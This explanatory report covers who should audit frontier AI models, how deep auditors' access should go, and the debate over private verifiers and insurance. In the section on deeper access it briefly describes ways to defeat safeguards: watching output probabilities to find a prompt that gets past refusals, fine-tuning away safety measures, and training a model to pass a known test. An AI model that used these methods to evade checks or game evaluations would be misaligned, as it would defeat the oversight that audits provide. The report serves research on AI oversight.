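# Public and private auditing of advanced AI: the theory, the proposals and the record

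## What an AI audit is and who can carry one out

An audit of advanced AI is an examination of one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, or of the company that builds it (the developer), against stated expectations about safety and security. Many writers call these "frontier" models, and the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A government that wants to know whether such a model is safe can send its own staff to examine it, appoint a private firm, let the developer choose and pay a firm, or rely on the developer's own checks.

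Relying on the developer to assess its own model is cheap, and the people who trained a model know it best, but Brundage and colleagues give two reasons why this may fall short. A developer can misjudge how its system will behave in use, and it has a commercial interest in releasing on time. Publishing more information would help only partly, because some details are confidential for good reason (an account of how a model might assist with a chemical weapon is itself dangerous) and others mean little to non-specialists. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, accepts that outside assessments can in appropriate contexts confirm safety claims, add independence and supply missing expertise. The harder questions are which outsider to use and how much access to give them.

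### Audits and evaluations

People who work on AI use the word "audit" for many sorts of test, as *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes. In a stricter sense, an audit checks a system or organisation against stated expectations and ends in a judgement that others can rely on. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, define audits as evaluating performance relative to expected behaviour. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires an external audit to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, so that people who depend on the audit can act.

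An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as "a set of tasks presented to a model". That definition comes from government AI bodies from nine countries and the European Union, working through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Suppose a developer has promised not to release any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. A tester asks the new model 300 questions about laboratory methods and reports that it answered 62 per cent correctly. This is an evaluation, and the score alone is not enough to tell whether the developer kept its promise. An auditor would use the score as evidence and check whether it crosses the developer's own threshold for danger. She would also confirm that the model tested is the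 same as the model on sale, try out the safeguards, and then conclude whether the developer did what it said.

An audit can check a developer against a law, an industry standard or the developer's own published policy. Brundage and colleagues point out that if a company claims only that it thought about safety before release, confirming the claim tells the public very little. They therefore want auditors to check companies against outside standards as well as the companies' own statements. They reserve the word "verification" for confirming a single claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training.

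Some papers don't distinguish between these terms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which compares auditing in nine high-risk industries, includes exploratory evaluations and monitoring under "audit". A recommendation about "audits" in one paper may therefore concern what another would call testing.

### First, second and third parties

Auditors conventionally classify audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited, and Raji and colleagues apply this scheme to AI. A first-party audit is one a company conducts on its own product. A second-party audit is conducted by the other party to a contract, or by someone that party hires. For example, a city that buys facial recognition software might have it tested for bias. A third-party audit is conducted by an "ostensibly independent" body engaged specifically for the audit. Their examples of third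 parties include the US Food and Drug Administration, when it checks a medical AI tool before it reaches the market, and Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar.

The word "ostensibly" matters because the company being audited may have influence over a third-party auditor. Facebook hired its own assessor, whereas a maker of medical software cannot choose its regulator. An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits may hope for repeat business, which a harsh report would put at risk. Brundage and colleagues also observe that when access to a model depends on a private contract, the developer can substantially affect the timing and scope of the assessment and what becomes public afterwards. An auditor may resist these pressures, but the label "third-party" is not evidence that it has.

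Some authors deal with the problem by narrowing the term "third party". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), on auditing under EU law, counts any firm under contract to the developer, including the big accounting firms, as a second party and keeps "third party" for organisations with no such contract. Facebook's assessor would not be a third party under that definition. Raji and colleagues keep the wide sense of "third party" but call oversight "external" only if the overseer has no employment or contractual tie to the auditee. A hired consultant can then be a third party without being external. This report uses "third-party" in the wide sense from here on, so a third-party auditor may be paid by the developer.

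There is a similar disagreement about whether journalists, academics and campaigners are auditing when they test a product without the company's cooperation. *Addressing the regulatory gap* treats research and civil society audits as audits, and as vital. Raji and colleagues value the work highly but say that it does not conventionally count as auditing, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires that the auditor have formal access to the system. These outside testers have no obligations to the developer, and they usually have only the access that any customer has.

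### Four types of auditor

For a government designing a system of audits, it is more useful to classify auditors by who chooses them. Stein and colleagues distinguish four types: a public body that does the audit itself, a private auditor appointed by a public body, a private auditor chosen by the auditee, and the auditee's own internal auditors. They compare the types on four qualities. Independence is the absence of conflicts of interest. Resources are staff, money and computing power, and the ability to move them quickly to where the work is. Competence is skill and experience in the kind of audit being done. Access is the extent to which the auditor can reach the data, technology, offices and people that hold the evidence.

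| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Likely high: the auditee neither selects nor pays it | Slow to expand | Grows where the public cares about the risk; rare skills are hard to hire quickly | Strong: legal mandate and security clearances |
| Publicly appointed private auditor | Potentially high: reappointment depends on the public body | Tendering adds delay | Draws on a wide pool of specialists | Weaker authority; may need clearance |
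| Auditee-selected private auditor | At risk: repeat business depends on the auditee | A market can grow quickly with demand | Draws on a wide pool of specialists | Weaker authority; may need clearance |
| Internal auditor | Low: shares the company's commercial pressures | Varies with the size of the company | Knows the product best; may know less about its effects on society | Usually the best, unless managers restrict it |

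Stein and colleagues assembled these idealised types from the auditing literature, and real auditors depart from them. Officials may hope for a job at the company they are inspecting, or politicians may pressure them. A publicly appointed firm may also be selling consulting services to the auditee. Internal auditors gain some independence if they answer to the board instead of to management. Governments can also change the entries in the table by granting access through legislation and, over time, funding the development of competence. For auditee-selected firms, *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* mentions bans on selling other services to the auditee and legal liability for false assurance. It also lists government selection of the auditor as a safeguard, which would make the firm a publicly appointed one.

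The two classifications only partly overlap. Internal auditors are first parties. The other three types are normally third parties, but a ministry that tests a model it is about to buy is a second party, even if the same officials also inspect other companies' models as third parties.

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and evaluates models before and after release under agreements with developers, according to NIST's 2026 announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Private evaluators, such as Apollo Research and METR, run similar tests, often by arrangement with the developer.

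### Three steps

An audit involves several jobs, so the question of who audits a model can have more than one right answer. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. Their example is a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule.

Developing the method means choosing or building a benchmark that fits the audit's purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to state exactly which ability they want to measure, such as answering graduate-level science questions. It also advises them to watch for "saturated" benchmarks, on which the strongest models all score so highly that the results no longer distinguish between them.

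Collecting the evidence means running the model through the questions. This can take a lot of engineering, and many things can make the scores wrong. A clumsy prompt can hide an ability the model has, and a fault in the software that serves the model can lower its score without anyone noticing. Judging the evidence means deciding what the scores imply, whether more tests are needed and what the developer should fix, and then writing the report.

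Different bodies can carry out different steps of an audit. A public body might set the questions, the developer might run them on its own computers, and a private firm might judge the results. This saves money and keeps the model on the developer's premises, but the firm has to trust that the developer tested the right version and handed over all the scores. A government can also audit the auditors, which involves the same steps.

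### Three objects

Stein and colleagues also separate audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit covers how the company runs itself: how it identifies risks and sets limits, who is responsible for what, how it handles data, and what it would do in an emergency. The auditor mostly reads documents. In a security audit, the auditor checks whether someone without permission could get at the company's technology and data, by hacking or by walking into the building.

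A model audit examines an AI model's behaviour, its abilities and the harm it could do. Benchmarks are the simplest tool. In adversarial testing, testers try to make the model misbehave, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a cyberattack. They may need expert knowledge of the danger they are testing for. Other model audits study effects on users and society by running experiments with human participants or monitoring how people use the system.

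Passing one of these audits is little evidence that a company would pass the others. A model that behaves impeccably may be stored on a server from which a competent thief could steal it. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole organisation's risk from a test of one component. None of the three audits covers the products that other companies build on a model, such as a hospital's chatbot, and these need their own checks.

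### Depth of access

The usual terms for how much access an auditor has to a system come from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies them to AI as follows.

With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to the model and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to possible next words. White-box access is full access to the system, including the weights (the numbers the model learned in training), the activations (the values it computes while working on an answer) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result). It also lets the auditor train the model further, which is called fine-tuning.

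Each level of access permits different tests. A black-box auditor can run benchmarks and write prompts by hand to try to make the model misbehave, but cannot study the model separately from any filter the developer has added. Gradients let the auditor search automatically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that do not appear in normal use. Because developers worry about theft, Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights.

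They add a category, "outside-the-box" access, for source code, training data, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor can have plenty of this material without being able to see inside the model, or the reverse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also treats information as separate from access to the model. It counts time as a further dimension, on a scale from no access before release to more than 20 working days.

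"Grey-box" is the least settled of these terms. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the logs, prompts and settings of a deployed system but not to the model's internals, which is roughly the access a company has when it runs someone else's model. Authors disagree about where to place the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Brundage and colleagues list it under grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues allow for it under black-box access. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" should therefore specify what it saw. Those details also help determine the audit's assurance level, a grade for how much confidence its conclusion deserves, given the auditor's access, time and methods.

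### Kinds of evidence

Which auditor should do which part of this work is partly an empirical question, and several kinds of evidence bear on it. Theories of governance explain why a government might share the work with private bodies and how that could go wrong, but not how often it does. Frameworks for AI audits describe what a thorough audit would contain. Comparisons with aviation, accounting and other industries show which arrangements exist and how they work, but industries differ in so many ways that it is hard to credit a good safety record to the choice of auditor. Experiments that assign auditors or payment rules at random can isolate the effect of that choice, but applying their results to AI means assuming that they carry over from other industries. New York City and the European Union already require audits of some algorithms, and their experience is evidence of how companies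 and auditors respond to a legal duty. Audits by outsiders show what people can discover without a company's help, and surveys of auditors collect the obstacles they report. Laws and bills show which division of labour legislators prefer, but not whether it works. The most direct evidence is the record of assessments of advanced AI models themselves, but much of it comes from voluntary arrangements in which developers had a say over publication, so the published assessments may not be typical.

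## Theories of dividing oversight between government and private auditors

A government can examine AI models with its own staff or have others do it, much as a carmaker can make its own seats or buy them from a supplier. Economists have a theory of this choice, and some scholars of auditing have used it. Lawyers have written separately about private parties that carry out public duties. Proposals for licensed private verifiers of AI came later, and most of the current disagreement is about them.

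### Markets, hierarchies and hybrids

The economic theory starts from transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, bargaining, writing a contract, checking the work and settling disputes. In *Markets and Hierarchies* (1975), Oliver Williamson, who did most to develop the theory, compared markets, where separate firms trade at a price, with hierarchies, where one firm does the work itself under the direction of managers. He at first thought that anything in between would be unstable, but by 1985 he had decided that such arrangements were common. The economist Claude Ménard, in *Mechanisms of Governance*, dates Williamson's full treatment of these "hybrids" to a 1991 article.

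Ménard (2004), in *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations*, describes hybrids as arrangements in which legally separate parties share or exchange technology, capital, products or services without common ownership, and rely little on prices to coordinate. Franchises, joint ventures and farming cooperatives are examples. He cites a study of 38 homebuilders, who chose over 80 per cent of their subcontractors by negotiation instead of formal bidding. Almost all the homebuilders had worked with essentially the same subcontractors for more than five years, and one had done so for 37.

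A common shorthand for the theory is

TC = f(F, U, AS)

Here TC stands for transaction costs, F for how frequently the parties deal with each other, U for uncertainty, and AS for asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses its value outside the relationship. Transaction costs per deal fall with frequency, because the parties can spread the effort of setting up rules over many deals and each can threaten to take its future business elsewhere. They rise with uncertainty, because nobody can write a contract for every eventuality or always tell who caused a failure. They also rise with asset specificity, because a party that has made a specialised investment cannot easily leave, and its partner can take advantage of that. The formula gives only the direction of each effect.

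Ménard finds that partners can rely largely on contracts when only one of uncertainty and specialised investment is high, but tend to give real power to a joint authority when both are. For instance, a group of French millers compete with each other for bakers' business but sell flour for bread under a shared brand. They gave quality control to a separate body that owns the brand, and set up an internal court with three delegates as judges.

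Audits of advanced AI seem to involve both high uncertainty and highly specialised investment, because nobody can be sure in advance what a new model can do, and an auditor may have to build test software and secure facilities around one developer's systems. Under the theory, close and tightly controlled arrangements would therefore suit these audits better than one-off purchases. Stein and colleagues adapt Ménard's framework to auditing, matching types of auditor to the conditions of an industry.

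But the theory needs some changes before it can guide public oversight. Ménard assumes that partners choose the arrangement that lowers their own costs, and that competition pushes them towards good choices. A homebuilder who hires a bad plumber bears the loss, but when a developer hires a bad auditor, much of the harm may fall on people outside the contract. A quick, friendly audit can suit both developer and auditor, and under the original theory, it would count as a saving. A government also has to count the harm to outsiders, so it can't treat low transaction costs as a sign that the arrangement is working.

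Long relationships also raise different concerns in auditing. Keeping the same plumber for 37 years probably means fewer disputes and less paperwork, but most regulators would worry about a company that kept the same auditor that long. The trading partners Ménard describes are at risk of cheating each other, while in an audit the greater danger may be that the auditor and the company become too close. Government also has powers that no trading partner has, such as compelling access or forbidding a release. Because it has no competitors, a poor division of labour could last for years.

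Governments were planning to mix public and private oversight well before ChatGPT. Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, studied the national AI strategies that a dozen countries, including Canada and China, released between 2017 and 2019. She read them as a form of hybrid governance, from the drafting stage to the creation of new oversight bodies. The strategies relied more on ethics than on rules. They also showed a strong and, in her view, deliberate preference for "functional indetermination", which roughly means leaving open who does what. Strategies are statements of intent, so her study is better evidence of how governments thought about the problem than of whether the mixtures worked.

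### Auditing the auditors

Legal scholars usually begin the case for private auditors with the shortage of government inspectors. McAllister (2012), in *Regulation by Third-Party Verification*, notes that in 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration inspected 115,000 of the 9.1 million food shipments that entered the country, or little more than 1 per cent. She proposes that regulators require companies to hire private verifiers accredited by the government or by a body it approves. The verifiers would report whether the companies are complying, and the government would keep the power to punish.

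Her examples include the European Union's emissions trading scheme, which covers the carbon dioxide from more than 11,000 sites in thirty countries. Each site's operator hires an accredited verifier and gives it access to the site's data. The verifier judges whether the annual emissions report is free of material errors, meaning errors above 2 or 5 per cent, depending on the type of site. The scheme gives officials a check on thousands of sites that they could not visit themselves. However, emissions have an agreed unit and a numerical tolerance for error, and nothing comparable exists for the danger an AI model poses. An AI verifier would have to use more judgement, and officials would find it harder to tell a generous judgement from a wrong one.

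McAllister argues that agencies should rely on private verifiers only if the agencies take on the job of "auditing the auditors". She points to the savings and loan crisis in the United States and the collapse of Enron, in which auditors hired by the companies they audited sometimes lacked independence. In her view, agencies must make and enforce rules about who may be a verifier, how companies select one and how the verifier does the work. Private verification therefore changes the skills a government needs, because it must be able to supervise the verifiers.

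Mendelson (2017), in *Supervising Outsourcing*, thinks scholars have been too quick to assume that an agency with enough money will supervise the private bodies it relies on. The agency may lack the expertise and information to judge their work, or face internal and external pressure to be lenient. It may also be reluctant to expose a bad verifier because doing so would undermine its claim to have dealt with the underlying problem. Conflict-of-interest rules that bind officials often do not apply to private bodies doing public work, and those bodies are often less accountable to the public for their decisions.

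One of Mendelson's examples is organic food in the United States. Private certifiers, who may charge the businesses they inspect, have to settle questions that the federal standards leave open, and so they make policy. An AI verifier who decides whether a safeguard is "adequate" would also be making policy. Mendelson accepts that private bodies bring expertise, and that an imperfect standard may be better than none. Her argument still raises a problem for private verification of AI, because the usual reason for using private verifiers is that government lacks technical staff, and the same shortage would weaken its supervision of them.

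In *The Audit Society* (1997), a book mainly about the spread of audits through British public life, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's records and control systems instead of the work itself. Organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check, and the audit can become a ritual that reassures outsiders whether or not anything has improved. An AI developer might, for example, keep a thorough register of risks and pass a governance audit every year while its models became more dangerous. Power's thesis is hard to test, since a ritual and a useful audit can produce the same paperwork, and it does not imply that every audit is empty. But it is a reason to have auditors test the models as well as read the policies.

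### Regulatory markets

The best-known design for AI comes from Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the scheme would cover. They set it out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and revised it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Their latest version is a 2026 article, also titled *Regulatory Markets*.

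They want to solve two problems at once. The first is a "technical deficit", meaning that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as safe AI into precise technical requirements. Most governments have responded by relying on industry standards bodies, which creates a second problem, a "democratic deficit", because many of the questions are about values. For instance, a 2021 international standards document treats bias in AI largely through statistical measures. Courts and regulators treat discrimination through legal concepts, case law and argument, and they are accountable to the public, unlike a committee of engineers.

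In Hadfield and Clark's design, the government decides what counts as an acceptable outcome and private regulators work out how to achieve it. The steps are as follows:

1. The government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be numbers, such as an accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety.
2. Companies and non-profits apply for licences as private regulators. Each has to show that its methods achieve the outcomes.
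3. The law requires developers to buy the services of a licensed regulator. A developer can choose among them and switch.
4. The private regulator sets detailed requirements, monitors the developer and can impose fines, using powers that come partly from its contract and partly from the government.
5. The government measures the results, and can suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

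Unlike an ordinary auditor, a private regulator in this scheme writes the rules as well as checking compliance with them. The regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark say they would not compete on quality, meaning how far they achieve public goals, because each must achieve the government's required outcomes to keep its licence.

They consider a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every developer of frontier models must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then decide which companies qualify, on the general principle that a company's tests should give high confidence that determined attackers cannot use the model to get better at producing certain toxins. At first the experts would have to decide case by case what "high confidence" means. They would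 review the companies often and add more specific requirements as the science improved.

The design could also work across borders. In another example, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness, some by auditing the training data, some by running statistical tests on the results, and one by putting cases to a jury-like panel. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A company could then enter several markets under one regulator without the countries having to agree on a common law.

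*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a similar but voluntary scheme. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would publish safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. Developers would join because certification would protect them from tort claims, which are civil lawsuits over injury or loss, when the harm comes from someone else's misuse of a model, unless the developer behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Developers that didn't join could still face these claims. Ball, a policy analyst, reasons that AI will be a foundation for other activity, like electricity or the telephone, and that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company.

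Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has turned the idea into model legislation and calls the private bodies independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Fathom's website describes certification as voluntary, but its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (2026) says verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom also wants IVOs to test models with their own tools instead of confirming what developers say, which would partly meet Power's objection. Legislators have since put versions of the model into bills and, in Connecticut, into law.

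### The argument from expertise and speed

An agency writing a detailed rule on how developers must test models for their ability to carry out cyberattacks has to draft the rule, consult on it, publish it and perhaps defend it in court. By then the models may be very different. Ball notes that developers already update models almost weekly. Ball adds that legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, would have missed some of them even though they were plainly at the frontier. A private verifier could change its tests as soon as they stopped being useful.

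The defenders' second point, probably the most original part of their case, concerns investment. Hadfield and Clark expect that overseeing AI will take new technology, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and that somebody will have to take financial risks to build it. An engineer who has a good idea for such a tool could leave an AI developer and start a company to sell it. Investors could back ten such companies, expecting most to fail. A ministry can hardly take such risks with public money, and government agencies tend to adopt technology late anyway.

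Government auditors can also be underfunded. Ball gives the example of the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress have often supported the controls, but the bureau has not had the money to enforce them properly and uses outdated computer systems. A private verifier funded by fees or philanthropy would not depend on an annual budget vote. Ball adds that developers may share sensitive information more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them. He also worries that every profession AI threatens, from teachers to lawyers, would lobby a single powerful regulator for rules that slow the technology down.

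Together, these arguments make a serious case for involving private auditors. A government that insists on doing all the auditing itself might audit very little and do it late.

The case against government oversight is weaker on recruitment and speed. Ball concedes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes have hired able people, and he does not list recruitment among the problems peculiar to government. States can also act quickly. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard, issued soon after the country's 2023 rules on generative AI, that requires developers to keep a bank of at least 500 questions a model should refuse and another 500 it should not. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Hadfield and Clark note, however, that a one-party state can intervene in companies more directly than a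 democracy can, and that nobody knows how the standard affects the quality of the systems.

A larger gap is that the argument supports private testing but does not establish who should hire the tester. If the aim is to bring fast, inventive engineers into oversight, a public body could appoint and pay them. The case for letting developers choose their testers depends on the claim that competition for developers' business produces better oversight, which critics dispute.

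### When developers choose their verifiers

Scholl (2026) argues in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that developers will prefer verifiers who are fast, cheap and undemanding, and that verifiers who want to stay in business will oblige. His main precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from banks for rating the banks' own products before the 2008 financial crisis. Customers may not correct the problem. Someone buying a building wants the fire inspector to have been strict because a fire could hurt them, but a company buying AI services may not mind a lenient verifier if most of the risk falls on other people.

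The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, makes a similar objection in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). It points out that under the leading proposals, developers would typically both select and pay the organisations that certify them.

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive works. A verifier earns $2 million a year from a developer, has five years left on the contract, and has found a serious problem. If it reports the problem, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will leave. If it keeps quiet, the developer will stay, but the government may find out and revoke the verifier's licence, which is worth $20 million.

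- The remaining fees are $2 million × 5 = $10 million.
- The expected cost of an honest report is 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million.
- The expected cost of leniency is the chance of detection, *p*, × $20 million.

The verifier profits from leniency when 20*p* is less than 5, so when the chance of detection is below 25 per cent. This assumes that the verifier cares only about money, that it always loses its licence if it is caught, and that it values a dollar in five years as much as a dollar now.

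The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the government revokes the licence in only half of the cases it detects, the chance of detection has to reach 50 per cent before honesty pays. The same is true if punishment would come so late that the firm discounts it by half, and part of Scholl's complaint about the rating agencies is that any penalty was a decade away. Other clients might also hear about a strict report. If four of them had identical contracts and each became 10 per cent more likely to leave, the cost of honesty would rise from $5 million to $9 million and the threshold to 45 per cent. If a public body assigned the work and the developer could not dismiss the verifier, an honest report would cost the verifier nothing and even a small chance of detection would be enough. Real auditors also care about their reputations and professional standards, so how much they yield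 to clients has to be measured.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might collaborate with developers to cheat on the government's goals. Their main reply is that the government would measure results and revoke the licences of regulators that let standards slip. This is plausible for self-driving cars, because officials can count crashes, but less plausible for catastrophic risks. Years might pass without an AI-assisted biological attack even if the regulators were lax, so officials could learn little from a clean record. They would need to repeat some of the regulators' tests themselves, so the government would still need its own expertise. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical staff.

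Hadfield and Clark also suggest that rival regulators would have a reason to expose one another's cheating, and that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. But only a handful of developers work at the frontier, so the government may not have fewer organizations to watch, and each client would provide a large part of its verifier's income. Hadfield and Clark warn that a competitive market of regulators would be hard to sustain where only two or three companies make a type of AI.

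Under Ball's safeguard, if the government revokes a private verifier's licence, every developer that the verifier certified loses its legal protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid verifiers with a reputation for laxity. The rule is ingenious, but officials might be reluctant to use a sanction that exposed several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once. Scholl observes that governments have deliberately avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few are left.

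Fathom relies more on rules about independence. It wants verifiers to have protections against conflicts of interest and financial dependence, and it criticises an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors. It speaks well of an Anthropic proposal that includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. Pooling could weaken the link between a verifier's report and its fee, depending on who decides how to spend the money. Fathom also concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than compulsory verification, which it favours for catastrophic risks. The two sides are therefore closer on these risks than the tone of the debate suggests.

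Scholl thinks that having the government assign verifiers at random would remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. That seems true of competition for developers' business, but verifiers could still compete for the government's business. An agency might send more work to firms whose findings held up when others repeated the tests. These firms would be publicly appointed auditors, and the scheme would probably have to be compulsory, since developers might not volunteer for an examiner they could not choose.

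How government pays verifiers also matters. *Both eyes open (2023)*, a game-theoretic study of regulatory markets, warns against rewarding private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because developers would adapt to the regulators' efforts, leaving less and less to catch. It recommends paying regulators by default and withholding the reward when they miss something they should have found, which again requires a government that can detect what they missed.

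### Mandatory insurance

LawAI proposes instead to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a model's danger has to pay the claims, whereas an IVO that approves a dangerous model loses, at worst, its licence. The insurer therefore has its own reasons to examine the developer closely and charge more for bad practice, even though the developer may still choose the insurer. Another LawAI essay compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for protecting them, whereas an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire that does not spread.

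Trout (2024) proposes a version with a larger role for government, called the AI Disaster Insurance Program. Developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to pay a fee for each training run, priced according to risk. Trout suggests basing the fee on the amount of computing power used, adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. This is easy to apply, but careful and careless developers would pay the same fee for equally large runs unless the formula also accounted for their safety practices.

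The most immediate difficulty with insurance is that insurers do not know how to price the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they cannot see which models their customers use, how customers manage them or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and the industry never developed a way to verify customers' security, so it could not demand better practice. Some insurers would prefer to avoid the risk, and AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

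Insurers may therefore need the verifiers that mandatory insurance is meant to replace. An article in Fortune (2026) in favour of independent verification says that insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic AI risk, and that IVOs could supply one. An insurer that hired the verifier would at least have a reason to want accurate findings.

Another problem is that an insurer cannot lose more than it owns. Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a worse one costs it nothing extra, so it has no financial reason to prevent the additional harm. A public fund such as Trout's could cover larger losses, but it would again require government to judge risk.

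Insurance also depends on liability law. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argue that insurers cannot price AI risk until governments make clear who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Ball thinks the courts are a poor source of that clarity. He recalls that in the 1980s uncertainty about liability left makers of vaccines and aeroplanes, among others, unable to afford or even find insurance. He adds that only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims.

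The two designs conflict because an insurer cares about a developer's conduct only so far as the developer might have to pay for the consequences, and Ball's scheme attracts developers by removing their liability for users' misuse. The insurer would have little reason to examine how developers prevent those harms, which would leave that job largely to the verifier. Ball allows for a compromise in which the protection covers only smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would then remain liable for the largest disasters, but insurers are least able to price those.

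## Frameworks for what an AI audit should cover and how much assurance it gives

Whoever hires the auditor, someone has to decide what she examines, how much access she has to the company and how much confidence her conclusions deserve. Since 2020, researchers have proposed a series of frameworks for these decisions. Most argue for a design without testing it on a real developer, so readers have to judge them mainly by their reasoning.

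### Early frameworks

By 2020, journalists and academics had exposed bias in several AI products, but usually after the products had been released and had harmed people. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies audit their own products before launch. The process, called SMACTR after its stages, begins with scoping, in which the auditors compare the product's purpose with the company's stated principles and ask whom it might hurt. In mapping, they record who built what and list the ways the product could fail. They then collect documents ("artifacts"), such as a description of the training data, test the product and reflect on the results. An audit can lead the company to abandon the product.

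Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary consultancy and its two clients. One client wants software that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The mapping stage shows that even the booth could fail autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photograph is unusual. The example makes the process easy to follow, but it can't show that a real team under deadline would notice the same problems, or that its managers would listen.

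SMACTR works best for a product with a known purpose. A language model has many uses, and other companies build products on it that its developer may know little about. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes three layers: governance audits, model audits and application audits. Application audits check each product built on the model and continue after launch. Results pass between the layers. If a model audit found that a model often states falsehoods about medicine, the developer could restrict medical uses in its licence, and the auditor of a hospital chatbot built on the model would know to check for such errors.

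Mökander and colleagues want outsiders to carry out all three kinds of audit but do not say which outsiders. Both frameworks are now mainly of historical interest. The 2020 process predates ChatGPT, and the 2023 paper's examples are GPT-3 and its contemporaries. Later authors kept the idea of layers and turned to two questions it leaves open: how much access auditors need and how sure they can be of their conclusions.

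### The argument for deeper access

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers. One bad answer is enough to prove that a model is faulty, but no finite set of prompts can prove that it is sound, because users might type something the set doesn't cover. This is central to Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box audits. They add that a developer who knows the test can train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its answers doesn't help much, since the explanations often differ from the real reasons.

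Each deeper kind of access lets an auditor learn something more:

- **Grey-box access.** Suppose the auditor can see how likely the model was to start its reply with "Sure" instead of a refusal. If rewording a dangerous request raises that probability, she knows she is getting closer to a prompt that works, even while the model still refuses.
- **White-box access.** Suppose she wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With prompts alone, she can only collect answers and look for pandering. With access to the model's internal computations, she can train a simple program to guess from them whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the program can't tell, the model probably isn't using that information. Researchers have also found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety measures, so an auditor who tries this learns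 what a thief could do with a stolen copy.
- **Outside-the-box access.** Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An auditor who sees the training data can trace a model's faults to their source.

The program in the white-box example might fail because it is weak, so the example is less conclusive than it looks. Casper and colleagues accept that methods for reading a model's internal workings are imperfect and that nobody has yet made the most thorough ones work on large models.

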